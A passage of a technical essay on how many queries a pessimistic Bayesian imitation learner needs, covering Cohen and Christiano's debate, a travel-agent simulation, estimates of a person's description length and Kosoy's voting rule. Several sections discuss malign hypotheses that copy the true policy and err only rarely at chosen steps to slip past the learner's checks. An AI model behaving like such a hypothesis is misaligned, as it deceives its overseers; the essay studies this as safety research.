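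The imitator can ask nearly this many questions. Suppose K = 10 and α = w/100, and 52 million rivals split the weight not on the true policy, about 2αw each. Each rival copies the true policy except at one step, a different step for each rival. The top set holds about 51,000 rivals at a time. If they err in order of rank, then at every step one rival in the top set disagrees with the true policy, the imitator asks, and the next rival takes its place. The imitator therefore asks at each of the first 52 million steps. In general, this list of rivals forces about 50/w² queries.

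All these queries are a side effect of the threshold. Each rival has less than a thousandth of the true policy's weight, and a programmer who was sure the true policy had a weight of at least w could have deleted them all at the start. The imitator keeps them because of the safety margin between α and w, which is unnecessary when the true policy is deterministic.

| Description length K | Queries forced on any learner that may never err, 1/w − 1 | Queries forced on the imitator by unequal weights, about 50/w² | Limit s from Theorem 1, for two actions |
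|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,023 | about 5 × 10^7 | about 5 × 10^19 |
| 20 | about 10^6 | about 5 × 10^13 | about 6 × 10^31 |
| 30 | about 10^9 | about 6 × 10^19 | about 6 × 10^43 |

Each extra bit of description length doubles the first number, quadruples the second and multiplies the limit by 16. So for deterministic candidates, the theorem's factor of 1/w⁴ is too large by a factor of at least 1/w². This counting doesn't cover random candidates, and nobody seems to know whether 1/w⁴ is too large for them. Li and his co-authors list as an open problem whether any general scheme can turn a method for noise-free answers into one for noisy answers.

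Their examples suggest that noise can greatly increase the number of questions a learner must ask. A learner that could see a coin's bias directly would need one look. If it sees only the tosses, their formula gives 184 tosses to get within 0.1 of the bias with 95% confidence, and about 18,400 to get within 0.01. To learn a rule that adds up d quantities with unknown weights, the learner needs to say "I don't know" at most d times without noise, but with noise the best bound they give is on the order of d³/ε⁴. Some of the extra factors in Theorem 1 may therefore be needed because of randomness.

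Random candidates that are hard to tell apart, however, also make similar predictions. Poland and Hutter examined a list of coins whose biases get closer and closer to 0.5, where the true coin is fair. The total squared error of a predictor that uses only the best coin is again proportional to 1/w, but it is spread over an enormous number of steps, with a tiny error at each. They call this tolerable in practice, but consider the list of switching sequences critical because the error there stays large for about 1/w steps. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* adds that, for coins, mild conditions on the prior guarantee a small total error.

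### One exception at step k

Single-step exceptions arise even under the ordinary simplicity prior, which weights programs in proportion to 2^-length and is not designed to produce them. This calculation is also not from the literature.

Let the true policy be a deterministic program with description length K. For every k, a slightly longer program runs the true policy but picks a different action at step k. The extra length is a fixed number of bits for the exception clause, say ten, plus a code for k. The Elias delta code, a standard way to write whole numbers so that no codeword begins another, takes roughly log2 k + 2 log2 log2 k bits, which is 15 bits for k = 511 and 25 bits for k = 131,071. Checking whether the current step is k takes hardly any computing time, so these variants also belong to the restricted class of programs that run in linear time.

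At the start, other programs hold nearly all the weight. With α = w/100, a variant then needs about a hundredth of the true policy's weight to enter the top set. No variant qualifies, because the clause alone takes ten bits, which puts a variant's weight below a thousandth of the true policy's. As queries eliminate the other programs, the total remaining weight shrinks, and the threshold falls in proportion. Once the true policy holds half of the remaining weight, a variant needs only 2α times the true policy's weight. For K = 20 that is about one part in 52 million, so a variant can be up to 25 bits longer than the true policy. The clause takes ten of those bits and leaves 15 for the number k, which is enough for every variant up to k = 511.

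From then on, at each step up to 511, the top set contains a variant that disagrees with the true policy at that step, so θ is one and the imitator asks every time. The answer removes that variant and leaves the next one unchanged.

| Description length K | 1/α | Last step up to which the imitator asks every time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 10^8 | 511 |
| 30 | about 10^11 | 131,071 |
| 40 | about 10^14 | about 134 million |
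| 50 | about 10^17 | about 34 billion |

These numbers are far below 1/α, by a factor of about 800,000 for K = 40. Most of that gap is due to the exception clause and the code for k. A clause of 20 bits instead of ten would make the numbers several hundred times smaller still. But the length of the clause does not depend on K, and the overhead in the code for k grows very slowly, so ten more bits of description length still multiply the number of steps by between about 250 and 1,000 in this table. The number of steps therefore grows exponentially with description length even under a standard prior. This growth corresponds to roughly one factor of 1/w, because the counting argument for unequal weights allows at most 2/α further queries once the true policy holds half the weight.

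The imitator may still query at some later steps. A step number such as 10^12 has a much shorter description than most numbers of its size, so a program with an exception at that step can still be in the top set.

The result changes little if the demonstrator acts randomly. Consider two variant models, one that gives probability one to her paying at step k and another that gives probability one to her refusing. Each takes about one more bit to describe. If both are in the top set, the lowest probability for either action is zero, so θ, the probability of asking, is one whatever the true probabilities are.

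### How many candidates each answer removes

Cohen accepted Christiano's construction but called such a situation "pretty preposterous" in the real world. He asked readers to imagine that the learner's first observation is the paragraph he was writing. He argued that at least half of the candidates with more weight than the true one would have predicted some other text. As long as observations keep removing a constant fraction of these candidates, the number of queries grows with log(1/w). Cohen called this the logarithmic regime and was not convinced that it ever ends.

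Christiano agreed that the number of queries would be logarithmic in practice for a while, but objected that the theorem then contributes little, because the result depends mainly on the assumption about real data. He wanted someone to state that assumption and prove a bound from it. Cohen agreed, though he suspected that the formal version might just be his English argument written in symbols and labeled "Assumption 2".

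They disagreed more about what happens after the easily eliminated candidates are gone. Christiano thought the logarithmic regime has to end if the list contains any malign hypotheses worth worrying about. A competent malign hypothesis errs so rarely that it may make no mistakes during all of a feasible training period. Suppose a million candidates are each wrong at one random step out of ten million. Eliminating one candidate then takes about ten queries at random steps, on average.

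Cohen answered that many malign hypotheses should err at the same steps, because some steps matter more than others, and that a single query would then remove all of them. Christiano doubted this because the imitator is almost sure to ask at a step where many candidates err, which makes that step a bad place for any of them to err. He added that if two billion such candidates each err at a different step and the demonstrator will answer only a billion queries, the average query probability at those steps can't exceed one half. Cohen objected that the imitator has no query budget, since it asks whenever the top set disagrees. He also cared less about the total number of queries than about the share of steps that need one in the long run, so he could accept even a very large total if the queries came far enough apart.

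Neither had data, and their dispute about timing rests on guesses about candidates nobody has observed. The exceptions under a simplicity prior give a simpler reason to expect the logarithmic regime to end, because they need no malign hypothesis. Cohen's estimate concerned candidates heavier than the truth, whereas the variants with an exception at step k are all lighter. Together these variants hold less than a thousandth of the true policy's weight, so they would barely affect a predictor that averages over candidates. The imitator still has to ask about them because its threshold is low.

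Raising the threshold α once one candidate holds most of the weight would end these queries. But the imitator can't distinguish the true policy from a malign hypothesis that has predicted well so far. If the leading candidate is malign, the true policy may be among the low-weight candidates that a higher α would exclude.

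## A simulation with half a million candidate policies

Cohen and Christiano presented no data for their argument, but the 2022 paper includes one small experiment. Cohen and colleagues gave the imitator 531,441 candidate policies and ran it for 32,768 steps. It made about 487 queries, or roughly one for every thousand candidates.

### A travel agent with three fussy clients

The demonstrator is a simulated travel agent who looks after three clients. When a client wants a restaurant for the evening, the agent sends her restaurant team four yes-or-no answers: whether the place should have many vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. Many clients like variety, so her answers are partly random. For each client and feature, the probability of a yes is fixed at 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

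Each candidate policy assigns one of three values to each of the twelve probabilities, so there are 3^12 = 531,441 candidates. The published posterior weights are consistent with a uniform prior, which makes K about 19 bits. There are 17 possible actions: the 16 combinations of answers, and doing nothing. The first client makes a request in a quarter of the steps, and the other two each make one in a sixteenth of the steps. In the remaining steps no client makes a request, every candidate does nothing, and θ is zero.

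A client quits if the recommendations made so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the right one. So a client who always wants a Michelin star quits after a single recommendation of a restaurant without one.

Cohen and colleagues set the threshold α at 10^-14, nearly 200 million times smaller than w. By Theorem 2, the probability that the true policy ever leaves the top set is then at most about five in a billion. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, the imitator made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries, about 1.5% of all steps and 4% of the roughly 12,288 requests. None of the 60 clients across these runs quit, but that is too few clients to rule out a quitting rate of up to about 5%.

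### Comparing 487 queries with a limit of 10^50

For 17 actions and these values of w and α, s is about 2 × 10^50. The comparison with 487 is imperfect, because s bounds the expected sum of cubed query probabilities over an infinite run. Arithmetic that is not in the paper shows that neither difference matters much in this experiment.

θ³ never exceeds θ, so the expected sum of cubes over the 32,768 steps is at most the expected number of queries, which is about 487, as estimated from the 20 runs. The theorem's bound on the sum is about 4 × 10^47 times as large.

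Any two candidates that differ about a client differ by at least 1/3 in the probability of a yes for some feature, so θ is at least 1/3 whenever the top set disagrees about that client's request. The imitator therefore asks often until the top set agrees about a client, and hardly ever asks about that client afterwards, even in an endless run. An imitator with θ = 1/√n would instead keep asking, but ever more rarely. At the stated request rates, the top set should agree about all three clients well before the last step, so a longer run would add few queries or none.

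Part of the gap exists because the theorem has to cover every list of candidates with the same w. Christiano's construction, with 531,441 candidates, could force 531,440 queries, about a thousand times as many as with the travel agent's list.

### Where the number 487 comes from

Cohen and colleagues do not explain the size of their count, but a rough calculation based on how fast wrong candidates lose weight gives a similar number. Suppose the true probability of a yes is 1/3 and the rival value is 2/3. A no is twice as likely under the true value, so each no doubles the true value's weight relative to the rival's, a gain of one bit. Each yes halves it, a loss of one bit. Since two answers in three are no, the true value gains a third of a bit per answer on average.

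Once the true policy holds nearly all the weight, a rival leaves the top set when its weight drops below α times the true policy's. To leave, it must fall log2(10^14) = 46.5 bits behind, which takes about 140 answers. A rival value of 1 drops out at the first no. If the true value is itself 1, every answer is a yes, and the rival value 2/3 falls behind by 0.58 bits per answer and drops out after 80 answers.

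Each query yields answers on all four of a client's features, so three clients would need about 420 queries if every feature took exactly 140 answers. But the number of answers a feature needs varies, with a standard deviation of about 34, and the imitator keeps asking about a client until it has settled the slowest feature. If each run draws its true policy at random, the slowest of the four needs about 165 answers on average. Three clients then need about 495 queries on average, with a standard deviation of about 51 between runs. The paper reports 486.75 and 52.63. It does not define the second figure, but a standard deviation between runs would fit.

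Cohen and colleagues also printed the posterior weights from one run at step 1000, and the numbers below follow from those weights. The lead is the distance in bits between the true value of the client's least certain feature and the nearest alternative.

| Client | Answers so far | Smallest lead | Chance of asking at the next request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 160 | 44 bits | 0.44 |
| 2 | 44 | 18 bits | 0.63 |
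| 3 | 18 | 2 bits | 0.86 |

By this step the true policy held about 80% of the posterior weight, up from one part in 531,441. The imitator had made roughly 220 queries, less than half the average for a full run. For the second client, the posterior probability that any of the four values was wrong was only about four in a million, but the imitator would still have asked about that client's next request with probability 0.63. Most queries in a full run therefore come after the true policy already holds most of the posterior weight, and they serve to push the weights of the other policies below a very low threshold.

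The paper works through one possible recommendation for the second client: no vegetarian options, a star, no local specialities, and a look that suits Instagram. The true policy gives this a probability of 2/9. One rival in the top set has the wrong value for local specialities and gives it 1/9, so the imitator uses 1/9. A rival that was also wrong about the star would give it only 2/27, but the two errors put that rival 22 and 25.7 bits behind, and the total of 47.7 bits is just enough to exclude it from the top set.

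The 18 answers about the third client are surprisingly few. At one request in 16 steps, that client would have made about 62 requests by step 1000, and the imitator should have asked about most of them. The code may have used a lower rate than the text gives. A lower rate would hardly change the total, because the number of answers the imitator needs about a client does not depend on how often that client makes requests.

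### Lower thresholds, more clients and finer probabilities

According to this estimate, the number of queries grows with log(1/α) rather than 1/w. Making α ten times smaller adds 3.3 bits to the required lead, which requires about ten more answers per feature and a little over 30 more queries in all, while s grows a thousandfold. Cohen and colleagues report results for only one threshold, so this prediction is untested.

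The prior weight w still affects the number of queries through the choice of α. With α = w/100, the estimate for three clients is about 285 queries. With 30 clients of the same kind, K would be 190 bits, each client would need a longer lead, and the total would be about 19,000 queries. The number of queries therefore grows roughly with the square of K, while 1/w rises to about 10^57.

This mild growth depends on how the list is built. All the candidates combine the same twelve independent parts, so evidence against one wrong value counts against a third of the list at once. The parts also never change, so no candidate copies the true policy for 20,000 steps and then departs from it. Candidates like that are rare deviators, and each would force a query. The simulation therefore supports Cohen's claim that ordinary evidence can remove many candidates quickly, but it cannot test Christiano's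 objection about the candidates that remain.

The three possible probabilities are also unusually far apart. If each could instead be any value from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, K would rise from 19 to about 80 bits, and with α = w/100 a rival value would have to fall about 86 bits behind to be ruled out. If the true value is 0.50, each answer separates it from 0.51 by only about 0.0003 bits on average, so the imitator would need about 300,000 answers to settle that one feature. It would ask for them slowly, because two candidates that differ by 0.01 in one feature produce a θ of only 0.01. Its errors in the meantime would be small, but the demonstrator would still have to answer its questions.

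Realizability also holds by design here, because the program that plays the travel agent is one of the 531,441 candidates. A real agent might remember what a client ate last week, or change her mind about him after a complaint. No candidate could represent either behavior, so the imitator might settle on a wrong policy and stop asking questions.

### Later work with the same top set

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published another query count for this rule. In his doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (2023), Cohen described the imitator as idealized and wrote that it needed more efficient ways to measure uncertainty. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues suggested that a group of separate models might stand in for the top set. They were reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there was a strong argument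 that the group covered all the relevant possibilities.

Practical systems that ask for help use other rules, usually in tasks that restart. In 2019 work by Menda and co-authors, which the 2022 paper cites, a group of imitators hands control to the demonstrator when its members disagree enough. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) bases its rule on conformal prediction, a method that uses a model's past errors to set a margin of error for new cases. Its training runs in episodes and can end when a preset number of queries runs out, so its query total would not be comparable with the 487.

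*How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes a closer attempt by a team that Cohen mentored. The team worked on a related reinforcement learner, which pursues rewards but asks a mentor for help when it is pessimistic about an unfamiliar situation. The original design is intractable except in very simple environments. The team trained an agent that relied on the mentor less as it learned and eventually stopped asking for help.

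*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses the imitator's top set to block actions rather than to ask about them. In its experiment, a program repeatedly chooses among ten options whose rewards depend on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 candidate theories. A reward above a certain limit sets off an explosion and ends the episode. The safeguard blocks an option if any theory in the top set gives it too high a probability of causing an explosion.

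Over 10,000 episodes, a threshold α near one blocked few options and led to frequent explosions. With α near zero, the safeguard blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but also little reward. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, which leaves little time for wrong theories to become much less probable than the right one, and this program has no mentor. The paper suggests adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour as one way to limit the overcaution.

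## Measurements of the information in a person's behaviour

The simulated travel agent had a description length of 19 bits. For a real person this length, K, is unknown, and the published estimates that might stand in for it range from about a million bits to more than 10^14. Much of that spread arises because some are estimates of the information in a brain's physical state and others are estimates of the information a person learns and retains. An imitator needs the information that predicts the demonstrator's choices to some stated accuracy, and nobody seems to have measured how much that is.

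### Bits in the synapses

Most neuroscientists think that the brain stores memories in the strengths of its synapses, the connections between neurons. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that a record of all these strengths would take 5 × 10^14 bits, based on about 10^14 synapses at about 5 bits each.

The 5 bits come from Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. In a piece of rat hippocampus, they found nerve fibres that had formed two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses had received the same signals, so they should be equally large if the brain sets their sizes exactly. The difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets their sizes. From these differences, the team calculated that a synapse can have 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits.

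Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, sorted the same 288 synapses with a different method and found 24 sizes, or 4.1 to 4.6 bits. Both analyses estimate precision from only ten pairs of synapses in one rat. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* compares several mammals and gives a lower range of 1.9 to 3.4 bits.

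The number of synapses is less certain than the number of bits in each. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, cites counts from 10^13 to 10^15. At 1.9 to 4.7 bits per synapse, the total could be anywhere from 2 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^15 bits.

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano wrote that the prior weight of the correct demonstrator is probably less than 2^-(10^14), so K is probably more than 10^14 bits. He gave no calculation, but 10^14 bits is one bit per synapse by the usual count of synapses in the human brain.

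A full record of the synapses probably contains far more information than a description of the person's policy. Many different synaptic settings may produce the same behaviour, and a description of the policy only has to identify the group they belong to. If 2^r settings out of 2^(5 × 10^14) equally likely ones behave identically, describing their shared policy takes 5 × 10^14 − r bits, but nobody knows r. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* makes a related distinction between what an ideal observer could read directly from the synapses and what a network can store and safely retrieve. Only the second amount can show up in behaviour, and the theory for calculating it is still at an early stage. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) claims that no framework existed for the information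 stored in a network's connections, and develops one for a simple type of memory network.

Zheng and Meister also consider their total a vast overestimate, and they tighten it by adding up the information that genes and experience could have put into the brain. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 bases at 2 bits each, so it can contribute at most 6 × 10^9 bits. Experience adds at most 3 × 10^10 bits, if a person absorbs 10 bits a second for a hundred years without sleeping. The sum is about 4 × 10^10 bits, or 5 gigabytes, which is about 10,000 times less than the synapses could hold.

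This argument depends on the rate of 10 bits a second. The senses deliver about 10^9 bits a second, or 3 × 10^18 bits over a century, and some of that might shape the brain without the person noticing. In response, Zheng and Meister cite an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual cortex adapted to a world in which edges spanned about 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180, but learning that takes only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. A large change in wiring can therefore carry little information, but the example doesn't show that all unnoticed learning carries so little, and Zheng and Meister concede that a faster route is conceivable. They also count only nature and nurture, although chance events during development affect the wiring too. If those events influence a person's choices, an exact description of the policy has to include them.

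### Bits that a person learns and keeps

Estimates based on memory tests don't require knowing what the synapses are for. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated the information in adult memory from how fast people take in material, how fast they lose it, and how much information their performance on memory tasks requires. His estimates were around 10^9 bits.

In the main method that Merkle describes, Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then answered questions about them minutes to days later. Many of the questions were true-or-false or multiple choice, so even a vague memory helped. Often a second group answered the same questions without having seen the material, and the difference between the groups showed how much the first had remembered rather than guessed. Landauer divided this amount by the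 study time and got about 2 bits a second for every kind of material. At that rate, a person awake 16 hours a day for 70 years would take in about 3 × 10^9 bits, before subtracting what is forgotten over the long term.

Merkle considers the result accurate only to within a factor of ten, and notes that Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle. The result could overestimate K, because a person remembers many songs and faces that have no effect on how she handles a complaint. It could also underestimate K, because tests of remembered facts don't measure her patience or her sense of fairness, which affect her decisions.

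Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how much information an adult English speaker has learned about the language. For each level of language, such as word meanings or grammar, they estimated how much learning reduces the learner's uncertainty. Their best guess for the total is 12.5 million bits, with lower and upper bounds of 0.8 million and 41 million. Word meanings account for 12 million bits, the sound sequences of 40,000 words and idioms for 400,000, and grammar for about 700.

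The estimate leaves out several things that an imitator of a person's writing would need, including which words tend to follow which, how people use context to convey more than they state, and what speakers know about individual people's habits. The researchers could not count the bits in some of these areas because they had no good way to list the possibilities.

One part of Mollica and Piantadosi's study comes close to measuring choices directly. They asked 251 people which of two words was more common, and 76.6% of the answers were right. A complete ranking of 40,000 words by frequency takes 553,809 bits, or about 14 per word. But they calculated that a person who only sorted words into four frequency levels, which takes 2 bits per word, would do about as well as the participants. Their formula counts every pair from the same level as an error. If people instead guess on such pairs and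 are right half the time, two levels and about 1 bit per word are enough, which agrees with the paper's own lower bound. In either case, matching the participants' accuracy takes a small fraction of the bits in the complete ranking.

### Bits that predict a person's choices

For an imitator, the relevant description is the shortest one that gives every action nearly the right probability in the situations the imitator will meet. Its length depends on how much error is allowed. If a policy consists of a million separate probabilities, stating each to the nearest hundredth takes about 6.6 million bits, and to the nearest thousandth about 10 million. Stating an arbitrary probability exactly would take infinitely many bits, so a finite K requires either a tolerance or a demonstrator whose probabilities have short exact descriptions. Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues relies on the second condition,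 since it assumes realizability.

Zheng and Meister's best-known result, that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second, looks at first like a measurement of this kind. They took it from a wide range of tasks:

| Task | How the bits arise | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute | 10 characters a second, about 1 bit each in English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 2^65 arrangements in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
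| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 5 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 2^226 orders in 12.74 seconds | 18 |

In their survey, reading, speaking and recognising objects reach between 28 and 50 bits a second, so 10 bits a second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

However, the rate at which a person's behaviour produces information does not measure the length of the rule behind it. The typist's 10 bits a second come from the manuscript, and her policy could be as short as "copy the page". Someone who decides every case by tossing a fair coin produces one bit per decision forever, although a few words describe the policy completely. The rate does limit how fast a demonstrator can teach an imitator.

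The measurement also depends on which movements count as actions. Zheng and Meister ignore how hard the typist strikes the keys, because this doesn't affect the text. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals for standing, walking and recovering from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", though he accepted the argument for conscious tasks. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) likewise interprets the 10 bits as only task-relevant information, and places much of the complexity of behaviour in the body, the senses and the surroundings. An imitator at a complaints desk can ignore how the demonstrator walks, but a robot that imitates her movements cannot, so the same person would have a different K for each imitator.

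Language researchers have developed better-suited measures. *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing* uses predictive information, which is roughly how much the past of a sequence reveals about its future. A predictor must store at least that much to predict as well as possible, and sequences with more of it take more parameters and data to learn. *Estimating Predictive Rate–Distortion Curves via Neural Variational Inference* adds a tolerance for error by estimating how much memory of the past a predictor needs to reach a given accuracy about future words. Both papers study language. Applying their measures to one person's decisions would require a long record of that person acting in varied situations, and even that would reveal little about situations missing from the record.

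| What the number counts | Source and method | Bits | Main weakness as an estimate of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths of all synapses | Zheng and Meister: synapse count times about 5 bits | 5 × 10^14 | Many settings may give the same behaviour |
| The demonstrator's policy | Christiano: informal guess | more than 10^14 | No calculation behind it |
| Genome plus a century of perception | Zheng and Meister: upper limits on what each can supply | 4 × 10^10 | Leaves out unnoticed learning and chance in development |
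| Long-term memory | Landauer: memory tests and rates of forgetting | about 10^9 | Includes irrelevant facts, omits skills and temperament |
| Knowledge of English | Mollica and Piantadosi: uncertainty before and after learning | 1.25 × 10^7 | Covers one domain, and only part of it |
| One person's choices to a stated accuracy | No published measurement found | unknown | |

A billion bits is a reasonable working figure for K. The best behavioural evidence supports it, but the true value could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller.

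### A billion bits in years of answering

On the worst lists of candidates, the imitator can need 2^K queries. If K is 10^9, that number has 301 million digits, and no improvement in answering speed would make so many queries practical.

A total that grows only in proportion to K can still be large. Suppose the demonstrator gives 1,000 answers a day and each supplies 10 bits. At 10,000 bits a day, she would need 100,000 days, or about 270 years, to supply a billion bits.

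| K in bits | Years of answering, if queries grow in proportion to K | Digits in 2^K |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 × 10^7 | 3.4 | 3.8 million |
| 10^9 | 270 | 301 million |
| 4 × 10^10 | 11,000 | 12 billion |
| 10^14 | 27 million | 30 trillion |

The travel-agent simulation suggests a total between these two. Its estimate for many clients, with α at a hundredth of w, was about K²/2. For a billion bits that would be 5 × 10^17 queries, which would take more than a trillion years at 1,000 a day. An imitator that has to learn this much entirely by asking would therefore take far too long, even with a list on which evidence accumulates smoothly.

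The estimate also depends heavily on the figure of 10 bits per answer. An answer can supply 10 bits on average only if the imitator considers at least 1,024 different answers possible. At a desk where the only choices are to pay or refuse, an answer supplies at most one bit on average, and the estimate rises from 270 years to 2,700. Answers also supply less information as the imitator learns to predict them. If it is already 99% sure of a yes-or-no answer, hearing it supplies only 0.08 bits on average.

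Longer answers provide more information per question. At 1 bit per character, a written reply of 500 characters carries about 500 bits. A demonstrator who wrote at 10 bits a second for eight hours a day would produce 288,000 bits a day and reach a billion in less than ten years. But only some of those bits would be about her policy, because part of any reply repeats the facts of the case and part is random variation in wording. In the simulation, an answer with a one-in-three chance of being yes carried 0.92 bits, but on average it provided only a third of a bit of evidence for the true probability over the rival value of 2/3.

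### Why the 270 years are not a minimum

The calculation assumes that the imitator has to learn all billion bits, and that it can learn them only from answers. Neither is necessary.

An imitator that only handles complaints at a desk never has to choose between two candidates that differ only in what the demonstrator would do outside that job. Most of the information Landauer measured may be irrelevant to the job in this way. If only a hundredth of the billion bits ever affect a decision at the desk, the 270 years fall to 2.7. That fraction is a guess, and a broader job would need a larger one.

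Recorded behaviour also supplies bits without taking more of the demonstrator's time. Someone who writes 2,000 words a day produces about 110 million characters in 30 years, which carry roughly 110 million bits, a ninth of the billion. Not all of these bits concern the writer's policy, and how many queries an imitator would still need after learning from such records is a separate empirical question. Records also cover only situations the demonstrator has met, so they may contain nothing about a rare situation in which a mistake would be serious.

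A single answer can supply far more bits than the average. In Holtman's example, where K was about 33 bits, one query was enough because the imitator had given the demonstrator's answer a probability of only one in 10^10, which is about 33 bits of information. Dividing K by the average number of bits per answer therefore gives a sensible estimate of the number of queries across many demonstrators, but not a limit for each one.

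### Why no measurement can fix K

A perfect measurement of a person would not determine K, because K also depends on the prior. A prior that gives half its weight to one demonstrator's exact policy makes her K equal to one bit, without any change in her brain or behaviour. A designer who could write down that prior would already have the policy and would not need to query her.

Mollica and Piantadosi's estimates for word meanings show the same dependence in a realistic case. If children are born with exactly the 40,000 concepts they need and only have to match them to 40,000 words, they need 553,809 bits. If they instead have to locate each meaning in a space of 300 dimensions, at 1 bit per dimension, they need 12 million bits. The adult vocabulary is the same in both cases, but describing it takes 22 times as many bits in the second. If answers supplied 10,000 bits a day, the first case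 would take 55 days and the second more than three years.

For a prior over programs, changing the programming language can lengthen K by at most about the length of a translator, because adding a translator to a program in one general-purpose language makes it a program in another. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one participant listed the choice of language among the ways a universal prior could go wrong, but another replied that any two universal machines that are not too crazy give similar weights.

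Whether the weights are similar depends on how one compares them. Suppose the translator takes a million bits. That is 0.1% of a billion bits, and it adds 100 days to the 270 years. But it can divide the prior weight w by 2^1,000,000, a number with about 301,000 digits, and a limit that grows with 1/w would grow by the same factor.

Setting the threshold α requires even more precision. If the programmers aim for a hundredth of w and the true policy is seven bits longer than they thought, w is 128 times smaller than their estimate. The threshold is then above w, and Theorem 2 gives no protection. They can guard against this by assuming a larger K, but each bit they add halves α and makes s eight times as large. The best measurement of human memory is uncertain by a factor of ten, which for a K of about 10^9 is at least hundreds of millions of bits.

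## Proofs that replace the prior weight with another quantity

A query limit that grows with 1/w is useless for a policy that takes a billion bits to specify. In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule whose query count depends mostly on the malign-to-true ratio ε/δ, where ε is an upper bound on the total prior weight of all malign hypotheses and δ is a lower bound on the prior weight of the true policy.

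Christiano had already warned in his first comment that a bad ratio would doom the whole approach. Cohen also argued that once the incompetent candidates were gone, the true policy's posterior weight would depend on the ratio of its prior weight to that of the malign hypotheses, and no longer on how small its prior weight was.

### A vote with a safety margin

Kosoy's sketch assumes two actions and deterministic candidates. The imitator first deletes every candidate with a prior weight below δ. At each step, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving candidates that predict each action. It takes an action if that action's total exceeds the other's by more than ε, or if every surviving candidate predicts it. Otherwise it queries the demonstrator and deletes every candidate that did not predict the demonstrator's action. It never rescales the weights, so their total shrinks as candidates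 are deleted.

Suppose ε is 0.01, and candidates with a total weight of 0.52 predict that the demonstrator will pay a claim, while the rest, with 0.48, predict a refusal. The imitator pays, because the lead is 0.04 and removing all the malign hypotheses would reduce it by at most 0.01. If the totals were 0.503 and 0.497, the lead would be only 0.006, so malign hypotheses could have determined the result, and the imitator would ask. When all the candidates predict the same action, the imitator needs no minimum lead, because the true policy is one of them.

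The imitator asks only when the weights of the two sides are within ε of each other, so the side that survives holds at most half the total weight plus ε/2. With ε = 0.01, the surviving weight is at most 0.505 after one query, 0.258 after two, 0.134 after three and 0.018 after seven. The weight roughly halves with each query until it is close to ε, which takes about log2(1/ε) queries.

From then on, hardly any lead can exceed the margin, so the imitator asks at almost every disagreement. Each answer still deletes at least one candidate. Every survivor weighs at least δ, so only about ε/δ of them fit into the remaining weight. Kosoy's total is therefore roughly:

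queries ≤ log2(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this gives about 17. A more careful count by the same argument gives at most 19, for a list that could hold a thousand candidates. The argument extends easily to more than two actions, because if the leading action is ahead of the runner-up by at most ε, it still has at most half the total plus ε/2.

The table takes δ to be exactly w and assumes 1,000 answers a day.

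| Description length K | Ratio ε/δ | Halving queries | Total | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2^10 | 20 | about 1,044 | one day |
| 30 | 2^20 | 10 | about a million | three years |
| 10^9 | 2^10 | about 10^9 | about 10^9 | 2,700 years |
| 10^9 | 2^30 | about 10^9 | about 2 × 10^9 | 5,700 years |
| 10^9 | 2^100 | about 10^9 | about 10^30 | about 3 × 10^24 years |

For a fixed ratio, the true policy's weight now affects the total only through its logarithm. When K is a billion, the ratio hardly matters until it reaches about 2^30, and beyond that it determines almost the whole total. Christiano agreed that the sketch settles the number of queries for Bayesian predictors and deterministic humans, but doubted that the ratio would be small.

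### Why the rule can ask so little

Kosoy's rule is consistent with the lower bound of about 1/w queries for a learner that must never err. In Christiano's list with N = 1,024, each of the 1,023 false candidates recommends the catastrophic action at the decision where it disagrees with the true policy. All are malign, so ε is 1,023/1,024 and the ratio is 1,023. At the first decision, 1,023 candidates disagree with one, and their lead of 1,022/1,024 is just short of the margin. The imitator therefore asks, and keeps asking until only the true policy is left.

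Suppose the candidates disagree in the same pattern, but the worst mistake is a refund one pound too high. Then no candidate is malign, and ε can be close to zero. The imitator follows the majority through all 1,024 decisions without ever asking, and makes one harmless mistake.

Deleting the candidates with low prior weight at the start also saves many queries. A cutoff at exactly w removes every copy of the true policy that differs from it at only one step. Under a simplicity prior, these copies caused the imitator of Cohen and colleagues to make many queries.

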